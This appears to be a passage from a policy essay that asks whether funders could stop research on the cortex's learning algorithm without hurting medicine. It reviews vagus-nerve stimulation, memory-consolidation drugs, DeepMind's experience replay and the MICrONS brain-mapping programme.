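Kilgard's group first hoped to treat tinnitus, a constant ringing or buzzing in the ears. One theory is that after hearing loss, too many neurons in the cortex come to respond to the same narrow range of pitches, and their combined activity produces the sound. The 2011 experiment in rats paired vagus stimulation with other pitches so that some of these neurons would respond to those instead. The rats' brain activity and their behaviour on a test for tinnitus both became more normal.

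The results in people were disappointing. *Vagus Nerve Stimulation Paired with Tones for the Treatment of Tinnitus* (Tyler, Cacace and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of 30 patients with the implant, 16 of whom received the paired treatment for the first six weeks. Their scores on a tinnitus questionnaire improved by 10 percentage points more than the control group's, but in such a small trial a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance, so the question remained unsettled. Patients whose tinnitus was a clear tone and did not come from an explosion seemed to do better, but when researchers divide 30 people into smaller groups, one group will often look promising by luck. A German guideline on chronic tinnitus, *S3 Guideline*, recommends against vagus stimulation because nobody has shown that it works.

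The contrast with stroke suggests that triggering plasticity may not be enough when patients cannot practise what the treatment is meant to restore. A stroke patient who reaches for a cup is practising the skill she wants back, so her movements activate many of the right neurons. A tinnitus patient has no similar way to practise hearing silence, so the researchers had to decide which neurons should change, and they chose the tones using a theory of what had gone wrong. With a better account of how the auditory cortex adjusts its connections, they might have chosen different tones or seen that the plan could not work. The theory of tinnitus may also have been wrong, in which case knowing the learning algorithm would not have helped.

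### Parkinson's disease and addiction

The main treatments for Parkinson's disease, in which people lose the cells that supply dopamine to the striatum, are older than the prediction-error theory. In 1957 Arvid Carlsson gave rabbits a drug that left them almost motionless, then got them moving again with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. By the late 1960s George Cotzias had shown that high doses helped patients. In 1987 Alim-Louis Benabid and colleagues reported that rapid electrical pulses deep in the brain could suppress tremor. Surgeons later moved the electrodes to a better place, partly because of experiments on monkeys that had mapped the circuits for movement. Those experiments were basic systems neuroscience, but they did not address how the circuits learn.

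The theory has been better at explaining side effects. In 2004 Michael Frank, Lauren Seeberger and O'Reilly asked people with Parkinson's to learn by trial and error which symbols were usually correct. Patients who had taken their medication were better at choosing symbols that had been right, while those who had not were better at avoiding symbols that had been wrong. Frank and his colleagues suggested that the medication prevents the brief drop in dopamine that normally follows a disappointment, so patients learn less from losing.

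This may help to explain why some patients start to gamble. A 2010 study of 3,090 people with Parkinson's found gambling or another problem of impulse control in 17 per cent of those who took drugs that imitate dopamine, compared with 7 per cent of those who did not. But doctors had already noticed the problem in their clinics, and they don't need the theory to treat it, which they usually do by reducing the dose or changing the drug.

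Addiction looks more like a disorder of learning, but the theory has produced few treatments for it either. In 2004 David Redish proposed that cocaine causes a burst of dopamine that no prediction can cancel, so the brain keeps raising its estimate of the drug's value. If so, rats should keep learning about new cues for cocaine even when an older cue already predicts it. In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found that rats largely ignored the new cue, as they do when the reward is food. This counts against the simplest version of the proposal.

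The best-supported treatment for cocaine addiction is contingency management, in which a clinic gives people vouchers or small prizes for drug-free urine samples. It comes from research on learning, mainly B. F. Skinner's work on how rewards shape the behaviour of rats and pigeons. Its inventors needed to know that prompt, reliable rewards change what people do, and they could learn that without recording neural activity.

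### Learning to use a brain-computer interface

Harnett's laboratory studied credit assignment with a brain-computer interface, which is also a medical technology. In patients with paralysis, electrodes record the activity of neurons in the cortex, and a program called a decoder estimates what movement or word the person intends. In 1969 Eberhard Fetz showed that a monkey could learn to make a single neuron fire faster to earn food, which established that an animal can learn to control a device with its brain.

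Later work confirmed that users improve with practice and that their brains change as they do. Zacksenhouse, Lebedev and colleagues (2007), in *Cortical Modulations Increase in Early Sessions with Brain-Machine Interface*, recorded neurons in monkeys learning to use an interface and found that changes in firing became larger in the early sessions. Wander, Sarma and colleagues (2016), in *Cortico-Cortical Interactions during Acquisition and Use of a Neuroprosthetic Skill*, describe controlling an interface as a learned skill that also involves brain areas not connected to the device.

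The most successful recent devices rely less on the user's learning. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reported that a man with ALS, who could no longer speak clearly, communicated through an implant that decoded about 97 per cent of his words correctly. He tried to speak as he always had, and the decoder learned to turn his neural activity into words. The team needed to know where the cortex controls speech and how to train an artificial network, but not how his brain learns.

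Some brain-computer interfaces aim to help the brain recover. Washington University School of Medicine's *Stroke-recovery device using brain-computer interface receives FDA market authorization* describes the IpsiHand, which detects when a stroke patient intends to move a hand and then moves it with a powered brace. Like vagus stimulation, the device relies on the finding that well-timed feedback while a patient practices can help an injured brain change.

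Brain-computer interfaces make it hard to separate learning research from medicine. Francioni and colleagues argue that scientists could not properly study credit assignment until an interface let them decide which neurons would earn the reward. Every clinical implant creates a similar situation, because its engineers know exactly how each recorded neuron affects the cursor or robotic arm. If the user has to learn to control it, the recordings show how a human cortex adjusts many neurons towards a known goal. Implanted electrodes cannot measure activity in dendrites far from the cell body, so their recordings would not reproduce the mouse experiment, but a theorist could use them to test competing learning rules. A funder who had promised to spare disease research could not reasonably cancel a trial for people with paralysis.

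### Does medicine need only to trigger plasticity?

None of these treatments required a full account of how the brain assigns credit.

| Treatment | Finding it needed |
|---|---|
| Vagus stimulation after stroke | A timed chemical signal strengthens what the patient practises |
| Levodopa for Parkinson's | Replacing lost dopamine restores movement |
| Contingency management for addiction | Prompt rewards change behaviour |
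| Speech implants | Neurons in known areas signal attempted speech |
| IpsiHand after stroke | Feedback during practice aids recovery |

Only vagus stimulation and the IpsiHand depend on triggering plasticity in a particular circuit. The record therefore fits well with the claim that medicine needs no more than that, and a funder could use that claim to argue that studies such as Harnett's are unlikely to help patients soon.

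The record is weaker evidence about the future, because no doctor has ever had the full algorithm. More than half of the patients who received vagus stimulation did not improve by six points. Dawson and colleagues also note that more hours of therapy, added drugs and other kinds of brain stimulation had all failed in earlier stroke trials. Someone who knew the algorithm might be able to choose exercises that produce change where a particular patient needs it, or time the stimulation better. For example, O'Reilly's rule implies that two patterns with the same total activity can have opposite effects on a synapse, depending on whether the activity rises or falls. If that holds in an injured human cortex, engineers could design stimulation to strengthen some connections and weaken others. Nobody knows whether it does, and conditions in the slice experiment were very different from those in a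 patient.

A funder would also have found it hard to apply the distinction at the time. In 1998 Kilgard and Merzenich were studying how the healthy cortex reorganises itself, and a reviewer could not have known that a stroke treatment would follow 23 years later. An exemption for research on triggering plasticity would probably have saved their project, but only if the reviewer recognised that it qualified. The experiment also supported part of a learning rule, since it showed that a broadcast chemical controls when the cortex changes. AI developers gained little from that part because they already had methods of learning from reward. The riskier knowledge, if there is any, concerns how each neuron gets its own share of the credit. A funder who held back only that research would not have held back any of the work that led to the stroke device.

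## Memory consolidation: the experiments and the treatments

Neuroscientists use "consolidation" for two processes. In the hours after an experience, molecules inside a neuron make a changed synapse last. Over the following days, and sometimes years, the cortex takes over a memory that at first depended on the hippocampus. Most of the drugs from this research act on the molecules, while AI researchers have paid more attention to the exchange between hippocampus and cortex. A funder might hope to keep funding only the molecular work.

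### Making a synapse last

When an experimenter sends a rapid burst of pulses into a slice of hippocampus, the synapses that received it respond more strongly afterwards. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Memory enhancing effects of BPN14770, an allosteric inhibitor of phosphodiesterase-4D*, describe two phases of this strengthening. The early phase lasts one to three hours and uses proteins the neuron already has. The late phase, which experimenters have followed for six to eight hours in a slice, requires the neuron to switch on genes and make new proteins.

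Much of what scientists know about the signal that switches on those genes began with studies of fruit flies with poor memories. In the early 1970s William Quinn and William Harris, working in Seymour Benzer's laboratory, trained flies to avoid a smell that came with an electric shock. They wanted to find the genes for the "learning machinery", according to *Twists to Classical Conditioning of Adult Drosophila*. Researchers damaged flies' genes at random and looked for descendants that could not learn to avoid the smell. *Shocking Revelations and Saccharin Sweetness in the Study of Drosophila Olfactory Memory* (Perisse, Burke and colleagues, 2013) counts about a hundred such strains from four decades of this work.

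Two of the strains, dunce and rutabaga, led researchers to cyclic AMP (cAMP), a small molecule that carries signals inside cells. *A kinase-dependent feedforward loop affects CREBB stability and long term memory formation* describes the steps. A smell lets calcium into certain neurons in the fly's brain, and a shock releases dopamine onto them. When the two coincide, an enzyme that rutabaga flies lack makes cAMP. The cAMP activates a second enzyme, PKA, which starts a chain of reactions that ends with a protein of the CREB family switching on the genes for long-term memory.

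Dunce flies have the opposite fault. They lack PDE4, the enzyme that breaks down cAMP, so cAMP builds up in their neurons. Since both strains learn badly, good memory seems to need cAMP in the right place at the right time, not just more of it.

### Why the brain might store a memory twice

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his severe epilepsy. Molaison, whom scientists knew as H.M. until he died, could no longer form lasting memories of events. He also lost his memories of the weeks and months before the operation, but he kept older memories and his intelligence. He could still learn some skills, such as tracing a shape while watching his hand in a mirror.

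*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) built a theory on this pattern and on later animal experiments. Monkeys whose hippocampus was removed did badly on choices they had learned two or four weeks before the surgery, but remembered older ones normally. Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of a frightening experience showed no sign of remembering it, while rats operated on later remembered it much better. Something must have happened to the older memories before the surgery that made the hippocampus unnecessary for recalling them, because ordinary forgetting would have left them weaker than the newer ones.

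The theory's explanation comes from artificial neural networks, which have trouble learning new things without losing old ones. Even a single unit with two inputs, working like those in the four-connection network, has this difficulty. Both of its connections start at zero strength. The unit has to learn two facts, that the answer is 1 when both inputs are on and that it is 0 when only the first is on. Each round of training covers one fact, applying the engineer's rule for credit assignment (error times input) until the unit gets that fact right.

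| After training on | Strength of first connection | Strength of second connection | Output, both on (should be 1) | Output, first only (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both on, again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| First only, again | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Learning the second fact halves the unit's answer to the first. If the trainer keeps alternating between the two facts, the strengths approach 0 and 1, which give the right answer to both. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found much worse forgetting in a larger network that learned pairs of words, such as "locomotive" with "dishtowel", and then new pairs, such as "locomotive" with "banana". People who learn both lists forget some of the first, but the network forgot nearly all of it. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference.

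Alternating between facts also helps a network to generalise. McClelland and colleagues trained a network on statements about plants and animals, repeating the whole set 500 times. Early on, its representation of an oak was closer to that of a canary than to that of a pine. By the end, it had grouped the trees, flowers, birds and fish correctly, although the training didn't specify how to represent them. The team then added only the statement that a sparrow is a bird, mixed in with the old statements, and the network also answered correctly about what sparrows have and can do.

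A cortex that learned this way would need many small changes, with new material mixed in with the old. But a person has to remember where she parked after parking there once. According to the theory, the brain therefore has two systems. The hippocampus immediately stores an event in its own synapses. Later it reactivates the event in the cortex, mixed with other memories, and each reactivation slightly changes the cortical synapses. Once enough of these changes have accumulated, the cortex can recall the event without the hippocampus.

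### Replay in sleeping rats

In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton published the best evidence then available that the hippocampus reactivates events. They recorded from 50 to 100 place cells at a time, which are hippocampal neurons that each fire when a rat is in a particular spot. Cells that had fired together while a rat looked for food were more likely to fire together in its sleep afterwards than in its sleep before. In 2002 Albert Lee and Wilson reported that the cells repeated whole sequences from a run along a track, in the same order but about 20 times faster.

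*Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* notes that much of this replay occurs during sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of fast electrical waves in the hippocampus. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues tested whether memory depends on these ripples. Their rats had to learn which three arms of an eight-armed maze held food. For an hour after each day's training, while the rats rested and slept, a computer detected ripples and cut them short with an electrical pulse. Control rats received pulses timed to miss the ripples. The rats with interrupted ripples learned the maze more slowly. In 2010 Valérie Ego-Stengel and Wilson got a similar result by having each rat learn two mazes a day and disrupting its ripples after only one of them.

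Antonio Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues did the reverse in 2019, using light to make ripples last longer, and their rats performed better on a memory task. Together these experiments are strong evidence that ripples matter, but weaker evidence for the theory's explanation of why. An electrical pulse interrupts everything the hippocampus is doing at that moment, and none of the three experiments showed the cortex taking over a memory.

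Later findings have complicated the theory. According to *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, consolidation extends far beyond exchanges between hippocampus and cortex, and includes processes within single neurons and regions. The cortex can also learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows, and some memories may depend on the hippocampus for life. The circuit model in *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* allows for both possibilities. In a simulation in *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, learning a second sequence damaged the network's memory of the first, and a period of simulated sleep improved its memory of both. This result supports the theory's central idea, but it shows only that sleep could have this effect, not that it does in a brain.

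### Did AI get replay from the brain?

Experience replay is probably the most often cited example of an idea passing from memory research to AI. For each move, a program learning to play a game stores the situation, its action, the reward and what happened next. It then trains on a selection of these records, often chosen at random, alongside or instead of the latest move. This lets it learn from each experience many times and mixes old situations with new ones, much as the hippocampus does in the 1995 theory.

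Experience replay helped make DeepMind's reputation. In a 2015 *Nature* paper, the company described a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. The program kept its last million frames of play and trained on random samples of them. When the researchers removed only this store of frames, the program's score on Breakout fell from 317 to 10.

The *Nature* paper called experience replay "biologically inspired" and cited the 1995 theory. In 2017 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and three colleagues wrote that theories of the brain's memory systems had directly inspired it. The dates make that origin doubtful, because Long-Ji Lin, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, published the method in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton's recordings. Lin's reason was practical. A robot's experiences are hard to collect, so using each one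 only once is wasteful. DeepMind's first paper on the Atari program, in 2013, credited Lin and did not mention the brain.

Hassabis had studied the hippocampus for his doctorate, so neuroscience may well have made him more confident that replay was worth using. That is a much smaller influence than supplying the idea would have been. DeepMind could still have built the program if funders had stopped all research on replay in 1990.

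Neuroscience has a slightly better claim to credit for a refinement of the method. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind had a program replay surprising experiences more often than routine ones, and it beat the ordinary version on 41 of 49 games. They cited findings that rats replay rewarded experiences more often, but they also cited a similar way of ordering a program's updates that computer scientists had published in 1993.

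The influence is easier to trace from artificial networks to theories of the brain than the other way around. Psychologists discovered catastrophic interference while testing these networks as models of human memory, and McClelland and colleagues used it to explain why a brain might need a hippocampus.

An idea from the synaptic level has probably reached AI more directly. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind were looking for a way to teach a network a new task without erasing an old one. They cited evidence from mice that synapses involved in a learned skill become harder to change, and in 2017 proposed that a network should minimise

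total penalty = error on the new task + constant × sum of [importance of each connection × (its change since the old task)²]

Changing a connection that matters greatly to the old task incurs a large penalty, so the network learns the new task mainly with connections that matter less. The team derived the formula from probability theory, and an engineer could have reached it without the mouse experiments. Still, it suggests that circuit research isn't the only neuroscience that interests AI developers.

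Neither method explains much of the recent progress in large language models. Engineers who train them get most of the benefit of interleaving by shuffling the training text. Consolidation research would be more useful for building a model that keeps learning from its own experience for years, as a person does, without repeating its whole training.

### From forgetful flies to fragile X syndrome

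The molecular research has gone further towards a treatment, and a company has tested the resulting treatment in two large trials. Fragile X syndrome is inherited and affects about 1 in 3,600 males. It causes intellectual disability and often autism, and girls usually have milder symptoms. The syndrome occurs when a fault silences the gene for a protein that normally limits the production of other proteins at synapses.

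In the 1990s Elizabeth Berry-Kravis and a colleague found unusually low cAMP in blood cells from people with fragile X syndrome. Flies without the equivalent gene also had low cAMP and failed the test with smells and shocks. As Gurney, Cogram and colleagues (2017) recount in *Multiple Behavior Phenotypes of the Fragile-X Syndrome Mouse Model*, other scientists restored the flies' learning with drugs that block PDE4. They also did so by breeding fragile X flies that lacked the dunce gene, because losing that gene, which ruins memory in healthy flies, raises cAMP.

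Older PDE4 blockers caused nausea and vomiting. Mammals have four versions of the enzyme, and the company Tetra designed a drug, now called zatolmilast, to act mainly on PDE4D, the version that seemed most important for memory. The drug relies on a single amino acid that primates have in this enzyme and mice do not. Zhang and colleagues gave mice the primate version, and these mice responded to about a hundredth of the dose that ordinary mice needed. Mice given the drug an hour before seeing objects were better at recognising them a day later.

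Gurney and colleagues then gave it daily for two weeks to mice with the fragile X mutation, ten to a group. The mice became calmer and more sociable and built better nests, and most of the improvement was still there two weeks after the last dose. *From Discovery to Innovative Translational Approaches in 80 Years*, a review of fragile X research, calls it surprising that this one study was enough to start trials in patients.

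NIH paid for some of the drug's development through a programme for new neurological treatments. NIH's institutes for neurological disorders and for ageing funded the first safety trial in people, according to CPHI Online's *New NIH-funded memory drug moves into Phase I clinical study*.

The first trial in fragile X went well. *Inhibition of phosphodiesterase-4D in adults with fragile X syndrome* (Berry-Kravis, Harnett and colleagues, 2021) reports a 24-week trial in which 30 men each took the drug for part of the time and a placebo for the rest. The trial mainly tested safety, but on the drug the men also scored 5.3 points higher on a measure of language-based knowledge, and their carers rated their language and daily functioning about 14 points higher. The Japanese company Shionogi bought Tetra in 2020, in a deal that Clinical Trials Arena values at $500 million, and this drug was the centrepiece.

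Shionogi then ran two larger trials, one in men and one in boys aged 9 to 17, each planned for 150 participants, according to Business Wire. In May 2026 the company told families that both had failed (Shionogi, 2026). The main measure for the men was a cognitive test of language-based knowledge, and they did no better on it. Their carers reported better language and daily functioning, but the boys' carers did not. Shionogi describes those carer ratings as the main measures in the boys' trial, but FRAXA's *Shionogi Update on Zatolmilast Fragile X Clinical Trial Findings* (2026) says the cognitive test was the target in both trials.

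The carers' ratings of the men may reflect a real benefit. FRAXA, a charity run by parents of people with fragile X, says that families still taking part generally believe the medicine works. But these families know that the patients are receiving it, which makes their impressions weak evidence, and the result that looked most convincing in 30 men did not recur in a trial several times larger. The extension study continues, and Shionogi is also testing the drug for Alzheimer's disease and a rare developmental disorder. *Advances in Fragile X Syndrome Therapeutics* (Meglio, 2026) describes researchers regrouping after this and another late-stage failure, with no drug yet approved for the syndrome.

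The fly experiments identified the right molecules. Zatolmilast raises cAMP and improves memory in mice, and people with rare mutations in PDE4D often have intellectual disability. But researchers could not predict from this work whether correcting one signal in adulthood would help a brain that had developed without an important protein.

### Strengthening and weakening fear

People can often overcome a fear of spiders through exposure therapy, in which they face spiders in stages until the fear subsides. They learn that spiders are safe more than they erase the old fear, and this new memory has to consolidate like any other. In 2002 Michael Davis's laboratory at Emory University gave rats D-cycloserine, an old tuberculosis antibiotic, while they were learning that a signal no longer meant a shock. The drug boosts the NMDA receptor, a protein that lets calcium into a neuron when the cells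 on both sides of a synapse are active. The treated rats lost their fear faster.

Davis's group began testing patients unusually quickly, since doctors had already used D-cycloserine, an antibiotic, for decades. In 2004 Kerry Ressler and colleagues gave the drug or a placebo to 28 people with a fear of heights before each of two sessions in a virtual glass lift. Those who took the drug were less afraid afterwards, and the difference remained three months later.

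The effect looked smaller when more people were studied. In 2017 David Mataix-Cols and colleagues combined data on 1,047 people from 21 trials in anxiety disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). At the end of treatment, people on the drug were better off by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect, and the difference was no longer reliable at follow-up. A 2014 trial in 156 veterans with PTSD found no overall benefit. In another trial, with 26 veterans, those who took the drug did worse than those who took the placebo.

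D-cycloserine should strengthen whatever a person learns in the session, so if she leaves still frightened, it could strengthen the fear. That may explain the last result. It also makes the drug hard to use, because the therapist has to either give the pill before knowing how the session will go or wait and give it afterwards.

Propranolol, a common blood pressure drug, became a candidate for weakening memories. In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux taught rats to fear a tone and played it again the next day. Immediately afterwards, they injected the amygdala with a substance that stops neurons making proteins. The rats later showed much less fear of the tone, but rats that had the injection without hearing the tone again stayed afraid. Recalling a memory seemed to make it fragile for a few hours, until the brain stored it again in a process neuroscientists call reconsolidation.

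The substance Nader used is too toxic for patients, so researchers tried propranolol, which blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline. Noradrenaline normally strengthens emotional memories, partly by raising cAMP. In 2008 Alain Brunet and colleagues, including Nader, had 19 people with PTSD describe their trauma and then take propranolol or a placebo. A week later, those who had taken propranolol sweated less and had slower heartbeats than the placebo group while listening to an account of their trauma. But in 2015 a team that included Roger Pitman, who had worked on the 2008 study, reported three further experiments in which propranolol did not have this effect.

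Trials that measured symptoms also had conflicting results. In 2018 Brunet's group gave 60 people with PTSD propranolol or a placebo about 90 minutes before they recalled the trauma, once a week for up to six weeks. The propranolol group ended 11.5 points better than the placebo group on a 136-point symptom scale. A French trial with 66 patients used much the same method, but overall the placebo group improved about as much as the propranolol group. Writing down a trauma and reading it aloud every week resembles exposure therapy, so it may have caused most of the improvement in both trials.

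### Stimulating the sleeping brain

Sleep stimulation is based directly on circuit research. In deep sleep, large groups of cortical neurons fall silent and fire again together about once a second, and hippocampal ripples tend to occur at a particular point in this slow wave. If this timing helps move memories into the cortex, stronger slow waves might improve memory.

In 2006 Lisa Marshall and colleagues passed a weak, slowly alternating current through the heads of 13 sleeping students who had learned a list of word pairs that evening. By morning the students could recall 4.8 more pairs than at bedtime, compared with 2.1 more after a night with no current. In 2013 Hong-Viet Ngo and colleagues instead played quiet sounds timed to the peaks of the brain's slow waves. Their 11 participants gained 22 pairs overnight from a list of 120, compared with 13 without the sounds. Both studies were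 small, and in 2019 Simon Henin and colleagues increased the waves with sound but found no improvement in memory.

Stimulation might most help older people in the early stages of memory loss, whose slow waves are often weak. In 2017, Julia Ladenbauer and colleagues stimulated 16 such patients with a current and found better memory for pictures, though not for words. A 2019 study that used sounds with nine such patients found no reliable average gain in memory. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether stimulation could slow a disease.

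Epilepsy interferes with consolidation more directly. In 2016 Jennifer Gelinas and colleagues reported that abnormal discharges in the hippocampus, too brief to cause a seizure, set off bursts of activity in the sleeping cortex that normally accompany ripples. The rats in which this happened most had the worst memory. This could help explain why some people with epilepsy have memory problems even when their seizures are under control.

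In 2023 Maya Geva-Sagiv and colleagues tried to strengthen the normal exchange in 18 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. A computer detected slow waves near the hippocampus and timed pulses to the frontal cortex accordingly. Well-timed pulses made the regions fire more closely in step and improved the patients' recognition of pictures the next day. This is the most direct evidence in people that timing matters, but it comes from single nights in hospital, and a treatment would need electrodes deep in the brain.

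### Could a funder keep the molecules and stop the circuits?

On this record, patients would have lost rather little so far if research on replay had ended in 1990.

| Treatment | Research it drew on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zatolmilast | Mainly molecular | Missed its main targets in two trials |
| D-cycloserine with exposure therapy | Both levels | Small benefit, unreliable at follow-up |
| Propranolol with recall | Both levels | Conflicting trials |
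| Sleep stimulation | Circuit | Promising but inconsistent small studies |
| Memory tests before epilepsy surgery | Circuit | In clinical use |

Only sleep stimulation would clearly have been lost, and it is not yet a standard treatment for anything. But a list of drugs and devices can miss a lot, as the last row shows. After H.M., surgeons learned not to remove the hippocampus on both sides. Brenda Milner, the psychologist who studied him, and her colleagues in Montreal adapted a test that puts one half of the brain to sleep for a few minutes, so that a surgeon could check whether the other half can support memory alone. This has spared an unknown number of people with epilepsy from amnesia like H.M.'s. The test came from asking where the brain keeps its memories, which is a question about circuits.

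D-cycloserine also shows why the levels are hard to separate. The drug acts on a receptor, so a grant reviewer might call the research molecular. But Davis knew what to test because his laboratory and others had spent years tracing how the amygdala learns fear, and a rule against circuit research would have stopped much of that work.

Scientists now combine the study of molecules and circuits even more. Perisse and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers change a gene or silence a cell in one small part of a fly's memory circuit to learn what a molecule does there. A funder could not stop the circuit research in such a project without stopping the whole project.

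Molecular research also provides clues about the brain's learning algorithm. The enzyme missing in rutabaga flies makes a synapse change only when a smell and a dopamine signal coincide, which is very close to the three-factor rule that theorists write as an equation. Scientists found the enzyme by looking for genes, so they would still have discovered this part of the rule if all recordings of neurons had been stopped.

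Funding sources don't separate medical research from research on learning algorithms here either. The National Institute of Mental Health supported the 1995 theory that DeepMind later cited, and the US Navy's research office contributed a fellowship. Alzheimer's laboratories now study ripples too. In 2019 Emily Jones and colleagues recorded brain activity in mice with a human gene that raises the risk of the disease, and found that those with fewer ripples early in life had worse memory later. Ripples might one day give doctors an early warning of Alzheimer's, but interpreting them requires knowing what normal ripples do.

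A narrower rule could stop only those recordings of replay that are made in healthy animals and have no link to a disease. It would be fairly easy to apply and would barely affect zatolmilast or the two fear drugs. It would also conceal little, because the main idea, which Lin had first, has been public for three decades. Researchers still don't know how the brain selects which memories to replay or how it fits them into existing knowledge. The answer would be useful both to an engineer who wants a machine to keep learning and to a doctor trying to design a stimulator that saves the memory of a grandchild's visit but lets the rest of the day fade.

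## Brain mapping as a test of the line

Byrnes wants connectomics, the mapping of which neurons connect to which, to go faster, even though many of the maps are of the cortex and he wants scientists to leave the cortex's learning algorithm alone. An American intelligence agency has paid for a map of the cortex, and a well-funded company plans to use brain mapping in its research. Both hope to find the brain's algorithms. If Byrnes is right that a map reveals little about how the cortex learns, funders can keep supporting a large area of basic neuroscience at little risk.

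### How to map a cubic millimetre

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste et al., 2025) describes how a consortium came close to obtaining both. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston showed a mouse video clips while a microscope recorded about 76,000 neurons in its visual cortex. Researchers at the Allen Institute then cut that piece of its brain into 27,972 slices. People watched the cutting machine in shifts for 12 days, because if several slices in a row had been lost, no fibre could have been traced across the gap.

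Each slice was about 40 nanometres thick. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) explains that the slices have to be thin so that anyone tracing a fibre can tell it from the fibres just above and below it. Five electron microscopes photographed the slices over six months. Software then joined about 95 million images, traced the cells through them and found 524 million synapses. Checks on small samples suggest that about 4 per cent of those are not synapses and that the software missed 11 per cent of the real ones, so the true number is probably nearer 565 million.

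The software also makes tracing mistakes, mostly with axons, the thin fibres that carry a neuron's output. By September 2024 the consortium had made more than a million corrections, but only 1,433 of about 84,000 neurons had proofread axons. An axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader can make about 500 a week. At a week per axon, one person would need about 1,600 years to proofread the rest, though software now makes some of the corrections.

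| Feature of the brain | What a wiring map shows |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Most connections, with some errors |
| How strong a connection is | An estimate, from the size of the synapse |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | Usually, from its shape |
| Chemical signals that spread outside synapses | Very little |
| Which genes are active | Nothing directly |
| How the connections changed over time | Nothing directly, because the map is a snapshot |

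### Why Byrnes would spare the maps

In 2023 Byrnes compared the connections in the cortex to the numbers inside a trained AI model. The connections store what the animal has learned and give only indirect evidence of how it learned. For example, the two-input unit that had to learn two facts ended with connections close to 0 and 1. Only those strengths give the right answer to both facts, so any rule that learned them would have produced the same strengths. Someone who saw only the finished unit could not tell whether it had used the engineer's error rule or trial and error with a broadcast signal.

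A real cortex offers more clues about the learning rule. When an axon forms two synapses on the same branch of a neuron, the two have had similar histories of activity, so Hebbian learning should make them similar in size. In 2019 Alessandro Motta and colleagues used such pairs in a map of mouse cortex to estimate the largest share of connections that this kind of learning could have strengthened. Their method narrows the possibilities but does not identify the rule. Byrnes accepts that maps contain some such evidence, but he argues that more maps would add little because scientists have already published perhaps hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex.

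Byrnes expects much more from maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks evolution has built hundreds of separate circuits there, each with a particular job, so a wiring diagram would explain much of how they work. Researchers have studied the hunger circuits closely because of obesity, but they have neglected many others. Cheap maps would cover the neglected circuits, although researchers would still have to interpret the maps and run further experiments. Byrnes would most like maps of human brains, since he suspects that human social instincts differ even from those of chimpanzees.

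Byrnes also hopes maps will make whole brain emulation more realistic. If scientists already had a map of an entire human brain when they worked out the learning algorithm, they might be able to emulate a person at about the same time as others built brain-like AGI.

The emulation essay argues that partial emulations would mostly help AI developers, and it supports this exemption only "a little bit". If the maps don't lead to an emulation, they are not much help, and if they do, they produce powerful partial emulations first. This is a good reply to Byrnes's hope for emulation, but it is less effective against his main reason, because a map could explain a social instinct without bringing anyone closer to emulating a person.

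A more practical difficulty is that the brainstem also contains part of the learning machinery. The locus coeruleus, a small brainstem region, sends noradrenaline, another broadcast chemical, to most of the brain. According to the Allen Institute's *out of the blue*, scientists studying it found a neuron longer than any previously measured in a mouse and a new clue to how learning works. Byrnes complains that researchers with a talent for algorithms study only the brainstem cells that connect directly to the learning algorithm. A funder who paid for brainstem maps to learn about instincts would also be giving those researchers more data on these cells.

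### What the intelligence agency got

IARPA paid for the mouse map through its Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) programme. It committed $100 million to the programme, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. The agency wanted software that could learn from only a few examples to recognise things in images as well as its human analysts could. Jacob Vogelstein, who ran the programme, told Quanta Magazine (2016) that the aim was to "revolutionize machine learning" by working out the brain's algorithms. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Joins IARPA Project To Reverse-Engineer Brain Algorithms* (2016) describes the university's $12 million share of the work as partly a search for the brain's learning methods.

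MICrONS was therefore a direct attempt to get from brain maps what Byrnes says they mostly lack. IARPA's *MICrONS* reports that in mid-2019 the programme showed for the first time that an algorithm informed by the brain could beat the state of the art, and that by the end its teams had delivered pattern-recognition algorithms that coped better with noisy images. The agency does not report that anyone found the cortex's learning rule.

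The AI results may also have depended little on the wiring data. In 2019 the Baylor team published a method that trained an artificial network to represent pictures somewhat as a mouse's visual cortex does, which made the network harder to confuse with noise. The method used recordings of brain activity and no wiring map. The consortium did not release its map of the cubic millimetre until 2021.

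Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) did find a pattern in the map's wiring. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons that respond to similar features of an image are more likely to connect, even when they are in different layers or areas. The team also used an ordinary engineering method to train simple artificial networks to classify images, and these networks developed a similar pattern. This makes the finding more interesting as biology but less useful for identifying the cortex's learning rule.

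This record supports Byrnes, but it comes from an early and limited attempt. A diagram in IARPA's fact sheet *MICrONS* (2022) leads from imaging the cortex "during visual pattern learning" to learning rules and then to AI. But the mouse in the map was only watching videos, not being taught a task. A project that recorded neurons while an animal learned, then mapped the same neurons, could reveal much more about the learning rule. Most of the new information would come from the recordings, but the map would show which neurons could have influenced each other.

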